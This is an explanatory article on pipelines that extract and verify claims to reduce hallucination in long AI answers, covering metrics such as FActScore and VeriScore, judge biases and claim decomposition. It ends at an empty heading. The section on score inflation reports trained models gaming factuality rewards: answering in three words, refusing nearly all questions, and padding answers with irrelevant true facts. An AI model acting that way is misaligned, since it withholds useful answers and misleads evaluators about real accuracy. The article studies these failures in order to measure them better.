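# Claim Extraction and Verification Pipelines for Reducing Hallucination in Long-Form AI Text

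## Why long answers collect false claims, and where a check can be added

Claim extraction and verification pipelines treat the claims in a language model's answer as separate units. Some collect facts before the model writes, some check a finished draft claim by claim, and some look facts up while the model writes. All aim to reduce hallucination, which is content that a model states as fact but that is false or not supported by its sources.

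In June 2026 the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on companies' use of AI agents after UBS, Swiss Federal Railways, Transport for London and NHS Greater Manchester disputed its descriptions of them, according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*. In the original analysis, *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero judged that only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to a real source; 28 had altered or invented details and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, inferred from the pattern of errors that an AI tool had produced them, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

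### Contradicted claims and unsupported claims

Researchers have used the word "hallucination" to mean different things. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how its meaning changed. The word first described machine translation output unrelated to the original sentence, then statements in a summary that were missing from the article, and is now used loosely for any fluent falsehood. In the paper's example, a model receives a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might not, because it is true.

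A contradicted claim conflicts with a source in the model's input, while an unsupported claim has no backing in any available source but may still be true. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, an article reports that a company's quarterly revenue missed analysts' expectations, and the model contradicts it by writing in its summary that the company exceeded them. If the model had added that the company employs 9,000 people, that claim would be unsupported but might well be right. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) notes that such additions are often accurate facts from elsewhere. Contradictions are usually called "intrinsic" hallucinations, and claims the source cannot verify are called "extrinsic." But *HalluLens* (Bang and colleagues, 2025) redefined extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data, so readers have to check which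 meaning a paper uses.

The KPMG report illustrates the difference between unsupported and contradicted claims. Its claim that the East Japan Railway Company uses AI agents seems to cite a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. The claim is therefore unsupported, and GPTZero reasonably calls it probably fabricated, but the omission does not prove it false. UBS, however, told the Financial Times that the report's description of the bank's AI agents was "factually incorrect". An editor can usually correct a contradicted claim using the source that contradicts it, but has to search further, hedge or delete when a claim is only unsupported.

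Liu and colleagues' formal definition of hallucination uses atomic claims. An atomic claim is a short statement of one fact that a reader can judge true or false on its own. An evaluator first decides what counts as the truth (a document, a database, the world) and which source wins if two disagree. The evaluator then labels each claim true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This definition is narrower than the one at the start of this section because it doesn't count unknown claims. It also makes long answers easy to fail, since one false date among fifty facts is enough.

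### The arithmetic of length

If each of the n claims in an answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n are right is pⁿ. For 50 claims at 98% each, 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.36, so almost two in three answers contain an error, though the average is only one error per answer. At 100 claims, the chance of an answer with no errors drops to 13%. For a 50-claim answer to have a 90% chance of containing no errors, a model would need to get about 99.8% of its claims right.

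Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, apply the formula to engineering documents such as parts lists, and they warn that it is more an "intuition pump" than a precise bound. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster. If the same 50 claims fall into ten groups of five, and a single misunderstanding makes every claim in a group false, there are only ten chances to go wrong, and 0.98¹⁰ gives about 82% faultless answers. The average is still one error per answer, but the errors are concentrated in fewer answers. Freeman and colleagues write that clustering can also push the chance of a faultless answer below pⁿ. That happens only if errors that cause other errors also lower the average accuracy. If p is held at its average, clustering leaves more answers free of errors.

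In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write biographies. They then split the biographies into atomic claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google results. A claim was slightly more likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), but claims further apart showed no correlation. The calculation compares each claim with the error rate of its own biography, so it cannot detect another kind of clustering, in which biographies of obscure people contain most of the errors. That kind probably matters more. Earlier studies cited in *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) found that accuracy falls for people and things that appear rarely in the training data.

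The other simplification is treating p as constant. When Zhao and colleagues asked for 100 words, about 94.5% of the claims had support; at around 500 words, 90.5% did. Support fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%, for descriptions of things other than people, such as viruses. The cause was apparently asking for more about the same thing, rather than length as such. In a 200-word section on someone's career, support stayed at about 92.5% whether 100 or 400 words on their early life came before it. When separate answers gave 400 words each to early life and career, 86.0% of claims had support, compared with 88.3% when both answers gave 200 words to each topic, for the same total length. Zhao and colleagues call this "facts exhaustion": the model uses up what its training covered well and continues with details it covered badly.

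These figures come from one older model, and their absolute levels are uncertain. The automatic checker agreed with human annotators on 89% of claims, so its error rate was about as large as the model's. The downward trend is easier to trust because the same checker scored answers of every length.

### Why supplying documents is not enough

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can supply facts that the model lacks. It uses the user's question to search a collection of documents and places the best-matching passages in the model's input. The model can then use facts that were never in its training data or that changed afterwards.

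RAG can still go wrong in several ways. The search may return nothing on a particular point, and the model may guess. The retrieved passages may also be false. Sadi and colleagues tested the effect of false text by putting a false statement, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, in a 31-line text and then asking for the fact. They used small models, with at most 3 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions. Some of the models used attention, the mechanism most deployed systems use to combine information across a text. All of these except the very smallest repeated the falsehood at least 94.6% of the time. The rate was still at least 93.5% on facts the models had answered correctly without the text. Models of a different design, trained on the same data, repeated the falsehood only 29% to 76% of the time.

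The prompts, however, included worked examples that told the models to answer only from the text, so a model that repeated the falsehood was partly following instructions. Builders of RAG systems often give the same instruction, so the result is still relevant to them. Sadi and colleagues conclude that retrieval changes the text a model reads but doesn't change how the model reads it.

A true and relevant document does not guarantee a true claim either. Of the 33 KPMG citations that GPTZero could match to a source, it marked 14 as failing to support the associated case study and another 7 as supporting it only in part. For example, the Austrian electricity company Verbund had announced an investment in Qurrent, a Swedish startup. KPMG's case study attributed Qurrent's technology to Verbund and added AI agents that manage smart appliances and car charging, none of which appears in the announcement.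 In the source cited for the telecoms company KPN, the "agents" are human beings. A RAG system can make this kind of mistake, whether or not one produced these passages, and a reader who checks only that the source exists will miss it.

Missing knowledge and misread evidence account for many false claims, and a third cause is the model's own earlier text. Each word a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can copy or build on its own mistakes. This seems to be a modest problem on average but a serious one when later claims rest on the mistaken fact. Zhao and colleagues altered facts in the opening sentence of GPT-4o's biographies, such as a birth date, and let the model continue. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point in the next sentence and did not fall over the rest of the biography. Sadi and colleagues took 111 answers in which a model had already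 built at least one claim on a wrong fact. Replacing that fact with the right one cut the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, though replacing it with a different wrong fact worked about as well. Few other statements in a biography depend on a birth date, whereas Sadi and colleagues selected answers in which a later claim did depend on the first mistake.

### Three arrangements, one biography

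Take a fictional engineer, Hanne Brekke, and a model that produces this biography:

> Hanne Brekke grew up in Bergen and graduated in civil engineering in 1954. She joined the national roads authority in 1959, designed the Sundal bridge and retired in 1991 after 32 years of service.

Brekke actually joined in 1956. The model had no reliable record of the year, so it generated a plausible but wrong one. It then used that year to calculate her length of service, so the text gives 32 years instead of 35.

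An extract-then-write pipeline places the check before the model writes any prose. To write a biography, for example, the model first receives the question and documents such as an obituary and a staff register. It lists the relevant facts: grew up in Bergen, graduated in 1954, joined in 1956, retired in 1991. A verifier, the model or program that judges whether evidence supports a claim, may then compare each item with the passage it came from. Finally, the model writes the biography from the list, usually without the documents.

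This approach mainly targets missing knowledge, since the year now comes from the register. If the pipeline includes a verifier, it also targets misread evidence, and the check is easier at this stage because it compares "joined in 1956" with one line of a register instead of a finished paragraph with two documents. Freeman and colleagues give a similar reason for separating extraction from writing: each step has a narrower task and a result that is easier to check. The weakness is that the writing step depends entirely on the list. If the obituary and register omit the year Brekke joined, the model should leave it out, but it may put 1959 back in anyway, and only a second check at the end could catch the error.

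Draft-then-revise works in the opposite order. The model receives the question, with or without documents, and writes the biography above, including the false year. A second step splits the draft into atomic claims. For each claim, the system searches for evidence and gives the verifier the claim and its evidence, ideally without the rest of the draft. The verifier passes "Brekke graduated in 1954" and rejects "Brekke joined the national roads authority in 1959". Finally, the model receives the draft, the rejected claims and the evidence, and rewrites what is wrong.

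This arrangement addresses missing knowledge after the false claims have been written, when the facts that need looking up can be identified exactly. If the first draft drew on documents, the arrangement can also catch misread evidence, provided the verifier does not misread the documents in the same way. It offers some protection against copied mistakes too, because a verifier that is not shown 1959 in the surrounding text is less likely to accept "32 years" because of that date. The dependent claim is still difficult to correct. If no document gives Brekke's length of service, the verifier can only report that it found no support. A person or model has to notice that changing 1959 to 1956 also changes 32 to 35, or the revised biography will contradict itself.

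With uncertainty-triggered retrieval, the system intervenes while the model is writing. At first, the model's input is only the question and the text it has written so far. A program monitors some signal that the next statement may be wrong, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. When the model reaches the year Brekke joined, it might give 1956, 1958 and 1959 similar probabilities. The system pauses, searches for the date, and adds the passage it finds to the model's input. With the register now in its input, the model writes 1956 and can calculate her length of service from the correct year.

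This addresses missing knowledge as soon as it shows, and also copying, since the false year never enters the text. It does little about misread evidence, because using the retrieved passage brings all the problems of ordinary RAG. It also depends on the model giving the false claim a low probability. If the model gives 1959 a high probability, no search takes place and the invented date stays. The model's wording is a poor substitute for this signal. Sadi and colleagues report that in an earlier evaluation of five models with downloadable weights, 77.4% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Measurements taken inside the model may do better. Sadi and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's internal activity indicated whether an answer was correct even when nothing in the text did.

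## Measuring fabricated content in a long answer

Comparing these arrangements requires counting false claims. Most evaluations split an answer into claims and check each one, as a draft-then-revise pipeline does, but then count the verifier's verdicts instead of correcting the text. Evaluators differ on which claims to count and what to divide the count by, and those choices can reverse a ranking.

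### FActScore, F1@K and VeriScore

The simplest score comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. If an answer contains T claims and a chosen source supports S of them, its factual precision is:

P = S / T

A model's FActScore is the share of claims in each answer that the source supports, averaged over the prompts the model did not refuse. The definition assumes that support is never debatable, that every claim matters equally and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly meet these conditions, so Min and colleagues used 183 of them. Based on human annotators' labels, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search engine Perplexity 71.5%. The formula is still in use, although those versions of the systems are obsolete.

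An answer consisting of one true claim scores 100%. In 2024 Wei and colleagues tried to fix this with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE, a checker that uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. They chose a number K of supported facts that a full answer should contain. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, give the resulting formulas:

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

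F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (R), so a low value of either pulls it down. R reaches 1 once an answer has K supported facts, and further facts can't raise it. R only approximates factual recall, the share of required facts that an answer includes, because it counts supported facts whether or not the reader needed them.

*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) keeps F1@K but changes which claims it counts. FActScore and SAFE extract nearly everything, including opinions and metaphors that no search could confirm, so an accurate answer can lose points for containing them. VeriScore counts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. P is the share of these claims that search results support. K is the median number of claims extracted per answer, across all tested models, for a given type of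 prompt. A model's VeriScore is its average F1@K.

VeriScore counts a claim as "unsupported" whether search results contradict it or are inconclusive, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model invents things. When Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the rest. Many of the claims that VeriScore counts as unsupported may therefore be true.

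Researchers still use these metrics in 2026, usually with newer models as the checkers. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore, and *IUQ* (2026) adapts FActScore's method for biographies and LongFact prompts, using GPT-4o as the verifier. Many papers now report several metrics together. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports precision, F1@K and a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's. *Beyond Precision* (2026) adds a recall measure that accounts for each fact's importance.

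### The same two answers under different values of K

Suppose answer A contains 10 claims, of which 9 have support, and answer B contains 40, of which 32 have support.

| | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1@K, K = 10 | F1@K, K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Answer B | 32 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

With K at 10, A's recall is 9/10 and B's is 1, because its 32 supported facts exceed the target. A scores slightly higher, 0.90 to 0.89. With K at 40, A's recall drops to 9/40, or 0.225, while B's is 32/40, and B scores much higher. B first overtakes A at K = 11. Neither ranking is the correct one. B offers 23 more supported facts and 7 more unsupported ones, which may suit a researcher who will check everything but not someone writing a patient leaflet.

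Real evaluations have the same problem. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model with five published methods for making models more factual, and scored the results mainly with VeriScore. When they rescored one set of biographies from the original model, F1@K was 0.442 with K at 5 and 0.331 with K at 29. Each K was a median from a pool of models they had scored, so adding a model to a comparison can change every other model's score. Wan and colleagues also object that K depends on the claims the evaluation pipeline extracts, including its mistakes.

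*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) drops K and reports the number of supported claims alongside precision, which seems the more honest choice. Wan and colleagues instead replace K with K′, the number of claims that human annotators think an evaluator should extract from the answer. Their recall score falls as the number of supported claims moves away from K′ in either direction. This penalizes repeated claims, but K′ comes from the answer itself, so an answer with a single true claim again gets a full score.

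### How scores rise without better answers

Saying less is the easiest way to raise precision. Zhao and colleagues' biographies had more support at 100 words than at 500, so a shorter word limit alone would have improved the score. Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case with FAITH, a training method that uses short question-and-answer data. When asked for a biography, the FAITH model wrote about three words. It had the highest precision of all the models, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained one, but its recall was 1.9% compared with 47.2%. A pipeline that deletes every doubtful claim also raises its precision by saying less. By contrast, in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a reward for the number of claims led to longer answers and the lowest accuracy of the approaches compared.

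Refusals can have a similar effect. Amatya and colleagues tested the published version of KnowRL, another of the five methods, on 500 short factual questions. Accuracy on the questions it didn't refuse rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, reproducing the improvement its developers had reported. But refusals rose from 10% to 93% of all questions, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

Wrong answers also fell, from about 440 to 33, which is what people want for some uses. The accuracy figure shows neither change. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, therefore separates coverage (the share of questions answered), the error rate among answered questions, and the error rate over all questions, which is the product of the first two. For KnowRL, coverage fell from 90% to 7%, the error rate among answered questions from 98% to 94%, and the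 error rate over all questions from 88% to 7%.

A model can also pad an answer with true facts that nobody asked for. When Chen and colleagues asked an early version of their model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored high on both precision and the number of supported claims. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that wrote at length. When they used a relevance filter to stop counting such claims as supported, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions. These figures are upper limits, because a human check found that only 55% of the claims the filter removed were irrelevant.

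Training against a score makes padding worse. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with different rewards and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the original model's:

| Reward used in training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
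| Precision and comparison with the original's answer | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model with the best precision and the most supported facts wrote the answers that GPT-4o judged worst. F1@K would also have missed the problem, because it is calculated from precision and the number of supported facts, and both went up. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) is stricter, counting a part of an answer towards precision only if it is both correct and necessary.

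Copying from source documents can also raise a system's score. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) argues that measures of faithfulness to sources favor copying. It cites earlier research on AI search engines in which answers with more precise citations tended to contain more copied text and to be less useful to users. Min and colleagues noticed that Perplexity often copied search results that had little to do with the person it was asked about.

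The same answers can get different scores depending on what the denominator includes. By Min and colleagues' published figures, ChatGPT's score of 58.3% leaves out refusals but counts irrelevant claims as failures. The score falls to 50.0% if refusals score zero, and rises to about 65% if both refusals and irrelevant claims are left out. The gap is larger in Amatya and colleagues' results. On general questions, the FAITH model often wrote nothing that VeriScore could extract as a claim. Its precision was 10.1% when those answers scored zero and 78.1% when they were left out.

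The last kind of inflation matters most for verification pipelines, because they may use similar verifiers to correct an answer and then to score it. Suppose a draft has 100 claims, 20 of them false, and the verifier rejects 10 of the false claims and 10 true ones. It scores the draft at 80% precision, which happens to be correct. The pipeline deletes the 20 rejected claims, and the same verifier then passes the remaining 80 and scores the answer at 100%. Only 70 of those 80 claims are true, so the real precision is 87.5%. The correction improved precision by 7.5 points rather than the reported 20, and it removed 10 true claims from the answer.

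Chen and colleagues acknowledge a version of this risk, since they used VeriScore both as a training reward and as a test. They ran it with different models for training and testing, which should reduce shared errors. But both versions follow the same procedure and rely on Google results, so errors caused by the evidence may remain. Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce the gain, but they used about a tenth of the training steps, so their result is inconclusive.

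### Faulty claims and thin evidence

Even an evaluator who avoids all these errors needs a correct list of claims. Wan and colleagues manually checked the 57 claims SAFE extracted from one 19-sentence answer and found fault with 39 (68%). Some were too vague to check, such as "The implications are significant." Others repeated each other, so one fact counted several times. SAFE's relevance check also wrongly removed a usable definition. One answer is too small a sample to estimate a general error rate.

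Their test of VeriScore was larger but relied on a model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to find the mistakes. The number of claims VeriScore missed ranged from 9.5% of the number it extracted, in answers written by DeepSeek-R1, to 18.7%, in answers written by GPT-4o. If these figures are right, extraction errors affect some models more than others and could distort a comparison between them.

The evidence is also often insufficient. SAFE and VeriScore check claims against the short extracts that Google shows under each search result. In Wan and colleagues' data, these extracts averaged 24 words, while the full web pages averaged 7,054. One test claim was that the smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's extracts contained scattered growth figures but nothing covering the whole period, and it returned "not enough evidence". FaStfact, Wan and colleagues' own system, downloads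 full pages and selects relevant passages. It found a table of yearly sales that implies average growth of about 37% a year, and correctly rejected the claim.

Both verdicts count as "unsupported", so the better evidence would not have changed this claim's score. Better evidence matters when a claim is true but the extract is too short to confirm it. The choice of source matters for the same reason. Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length, and the ranking of the methods changed.

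Wan and colleagues also compared several evaluation systems with human annotations of 400 answers. The average F1@K′ was 0.792 from the annotations, 0.780 from FaStfact, 0.899 from VeriScore and 0.960 from SAFE, so the older systems scored the answers too high. The comparison probably favors FaStfact, because the annotators made the reference list by correcting its output. FaStfact also made larger errors in some categories, which partly cancelled out in the average. It scored biographies at 0.677, compared with 0.522 from the annotations, and open-ended questions from the HelloBench benchmark at 0.774, compared with 0.889.

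### Biases of language models as judges

Almost all these scores depend on a language model, which either verifies single claims or compares whole answers to produce a win rate. Researchers have mostly studied bias in models that judge whole answers, where style can have more influence.

Early studies found that judges favored longer answers, but this may now be a smaller problem. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). But they used only one set of judging instructions, and the bias may return under others. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, cite an experiment in which long medical answers kept high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. Longer answers can be better, so *PRIMEAPE* (2026)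 measures how much more often a judge picks the longer answer than people do.

The order of the answers still affects some judges. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the most affected judge, Qwen 3 8B, deviated by 19 percentage points from an even split between the two positions, although it was highly consistent when repeating the same comparison. Evaluators can therefore detect this bias by showing each pair in both orders, but not by repeating a comparison in the same order.

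A model's preference for its own answers is harder to remove. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did, and all eight showed the bias. Removing the scoring criteria did not eliminate it, and revealing the models' names weakened it only slightly.

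Style is one possible explanation. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that model judges rated text higher than people did when the text was predictable to the model. Another possibility is that a model accepts its own mistakes because it has learned them as facts. Checking a single claim against a passage leaves less room for either effect, so the 1.22 positions are weak evidence of how biased a verifier would be. A verifier that relies on memory as well as evidence could still repeat the writer's errors.

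A second judge helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels drawn from several model families, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favor models that behave like them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the correlation between judges' errors as part of their reliability, since two judges that fail on the same claims will agree on the wrong answer. Amatya and colleagues checked their results on short questions by replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b. This changed up to a third of the labels on one benchmark, but the two methods that had done much worse than the untrained model still did.

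Human checks are more convincing when the annotators cannot see the automatic verdicts. In Amatya and colleagues' study, two authors independently labeled the same 300 claims without seeing those verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched their label on 84% of claims. Cohen's kappa was 0.65, on a scale that corrects for chance agreement, with 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators agreed on only 78% of claims, so the human labels are uncertain too.

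Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If those rates held for the untrained model's biographies, its real precision would be about 57% instead of the reported 35%. This estimate is rough because the rates combine answers from six models and leave out the claims on which the annotators disagreed. The audit also covered only 50 claims per model, too few to show whether VeriScore wrongly rejected claims equally often for each model.

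## Splitting text into checkable claims

An extractor turns a text into the list of claims that the verifier will check. It splits the text into atomic claims (decomposition) and rewrites each one so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text (decontextualization). The verifier checks only these claims, so it misses any fact the extractor drops and may misjudge any fact the extractor distorts.

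### One passage, step by step

Suppose the biography of Hanne Brekke, the fictional engineer, continues:

> Her finest work is the Sundal bridge, which she designed with Arne Lund. Because the ferry there had sunk in 1961, the authority opened it in 1964, two years early.

Most extractors prompt a language model with one sentence at a time, along with the user's question and a few neighboring sentences for context. The model first selects the parts that evidence could confirm or refute. "Finest work" is an opinion, so the model cuts the first sentence to "She designed the Sundal bridge with Arne Lund" and keeps all of the second.

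Next, the model resolves references. "She" is Hanne Brekke, "there" is Sundal, and "the authority" is the national roads authority from earlier in the biography. "It" could grammatically refer to the ferry, but a sunken ferry can't be opened, so "it" must be the bridge.

The model then splits the compound sentence and rewrites each piece to stand alone. This step tends to drop connecting words such as "because". In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) therefore have the model list relations such as cause, time and comparison before splitting the sentence.

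| Good extraction | Bad extraction |
|---|---|
| Hanne Brekke designed the Sundal bridge with Arne Lund. | The Sundal bridge is Brekke's finest work. |
| The Sundal ferry sank in 1961. | The ferry sank. |
| The national roads authority opened the Sundal bridge in 1964. | The authority opened it in 1964. |
| The Sundal bridge opened two years earlier than planned. | The Sundal bridge is a bridge. |
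| The authority opened the Sundal bridge early because the Sundal ferry had sunk. | (nothing about the cause) |

No search can settle the first bad claim, and "The ferry sank" is true of many ferries. "The Sundal bridge is a bridge" will always pass, which raises the precision score without showing that the text is accurate. If the bridge opened early for some other reason, the verifier can't detect the error from the bad list.

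Selection strongly affects how well an extractor works. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) tested their own extractor, Claimify, on 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers. Human annotators found that 63% of the sentences contained a factual claim, and Claimify sorted 91.8% of the sentences correctly. SAFE correctly skipped only 6.5% of the sentences that had nothing to check. VeriScore made the opposite mistake and left out too much, covering 56% of the checkable details, compared with 88% for Claimify. Removing Claimify's selection stage lowered its score for covering the right details from 83.7 to 54.4, a much bigger loss than from removing any other stage tested. Metropolitansky and Larson designed both the system and the test, so the exact margins deserve some caution.

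### How small a claim should be

Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson start from "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which clearly contains two claims, and show that an extractor could keep splitting until it reached "California exists". An extraction prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) uses a more practical rule: split a conjunction when its parts could get different verdicts, and keep dates, quantities and negations.

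Claims that are too large can hide errors. *CREDENCE* (2026) warns that strong evidence for two parts of a three-part claim can mask a contradiction of the third. But splitting text too finely separates facts from their qualifications. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, use the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Without the date and the exclusion, a verifier might compare the number with the wrong statistic. If the claim includes both, a wrong year makes the whole claim fail even when the other details are correct.

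TriQua keeps the core statement and attaches each qualification as a separate item with its own verdict, so a wrong year lowers the score by one point out of three. On 157 biographies, its scores correlated with human scores at about 0.9, but so did those of an older system that uses plain subject-relation-object triples, so the gain in scoring is small. Identifying the year as the error may be more useful for a pipeline that has to correct the text.

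### When splitting lowers accuracy

Splitting a text into claims sometimes makes the verdicts worse, although it is meant to make verification easier. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared two ways of reaching a single verdict on each text, either checking it whole or checking its extracted claims and combining the results. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts. Guessing would score 50%.

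| Text | Verifier | Whole text | VeriScore's claims | FActScore's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore (weaker) | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck (stronger) | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off:

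Gain = A(k_d) × (1 − E) − A(k_o) × (1 − e)

Here A(k_o) is the verifier's accuracy on the original text, and A(k_d) is its accuracy on the simpler claims. The error rate e comes from one search for evidence, while E comes from all the searches and the splitting. For illustration, if e were 5% and E were 15%, a weak verifier whose accuracy rose from 60% on whole texts to 80% on single claims would gain 11 points overall. A strong verifier that went from 85% to 90% would lose about 4 points, because it already had little difficulty with whole texts.

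In another experiment, GPT-4o split texts made up of one to nine single-sentence claims into a fixed number of pieces. Splitting a one-claim text into nine pieces lowered the F1 score from 0.94 to 0.85. For nine-claim texts, F1 was 0.62 without splitting, 0.73 with six pieces, and 0.62 again with nine.

These tests check whether a whole text is correct. A draft-then-revise pipeline must also find which part is wrong, so it needs some splitting even if splitting doesn't improve the overall verdict. The results are therefore evidence against unnecessary splitting, which also costs money. *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent benefit from splitting claims that were already short, at two to four times the cost.

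Each sub-claim also needs its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each sub-claim came with its own evidence. When the sub-claims shared the original claim's evidence, splitting made almost no difference on that dataset and lowered F1 by 0.07 on another.

Studies disagree on whether splitting numerical claims helps verification. *QuanTemp* (2024) reported a large improvement from splitting, while *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that sub-questions hurt performance because some of them led the model to reason about side issues. In the later experiment, the model also reasoned through each claim several times. Those attempts already covered different aspects of the claim, so splitting had less to add.

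### How much context to add back

A verifier can't check "He was a director" without knowing who "he" is, but decontextualization often adds more than a name. In an example from *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024), the claim becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". The verifier must then also judge his influence and the decade, and will probably reject the claim even though Tarantino is a director. *DnDScore* instead gives the verifier both versions, the short claim to judge and the long one as context.

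Adding context to sentences before splitting them causes a different problem, because the context itself is split into claims. "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker" may then appear once for every sentence about him and be counted each time.

The choice of method changes scores a great deal. Wanner and colleagues scored the same set of biographies from 12 models in three ways. Support was 33.0% when the extractor only split the sentences, 46.0% when it split them and then added context, and 61.5% when it added context before splitting and the verifier used DnDScore. This spread is good evidence that the scores are fragile, but it doesn't show which score is closest to the truth.

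Metropolitansky and Larson propose that missing context matters if adding it would change the verdict. Suppose a sentence reports that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find that he opposes regulating AI, and the verifier will wrongly reject the claim. They wrote the fullest possible version of each extracted claim, searched for evidence for both versions and compared the verdicts. When they used Google for the searches, missing context led to conflicting verdicts for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 12% to 13% of those from three other extractors.

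An extractor that rewrites claims may also correct the text by accident. If the draft has a wrong date, the model may write the right one into the claim. The verifier then passes the claim, and the error stays in the draft. The system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) prevents this by copying claims word for word, but this leaves any pronouns in place. Claimify adds context but puts it in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that a later step can treat the additions as less reliable.

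Extracted claims seem to rarely distort the original answer. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims and found one that misstated the answer and 13 that made no sense on their own.

### Sentences with two readings

Some sentences stay ambiguous no matter how much context the extractor reads. One of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". This could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context mentions that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, most readers would conclude that each did one. If the context only describes both companies as "environmental pioneers", readers couldn't tell which meaning was intended.

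Claimify prompts a model to judge whether readers would probably agree on a sentence's meaning. If they would not, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence, even if part of it is clear. This rule removed 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model.

When measuring accuracy, skipping an unclear sentence seems a reasonable tradeoff because it avoids checking claims the writer never made. It is riskier in a pipeline that corrects drafts, because the sentence stays in the text unchecked. It would be better to send the sentence back to the writing model for clearer wording.

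The ambiguity check also does not catch missing information. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous word, but nobody can verify it without knowing the period it covers. Claimify may accept it anyway, because rejecting every undated sentence would leave too little to check.

### Conditions and relations that go missing

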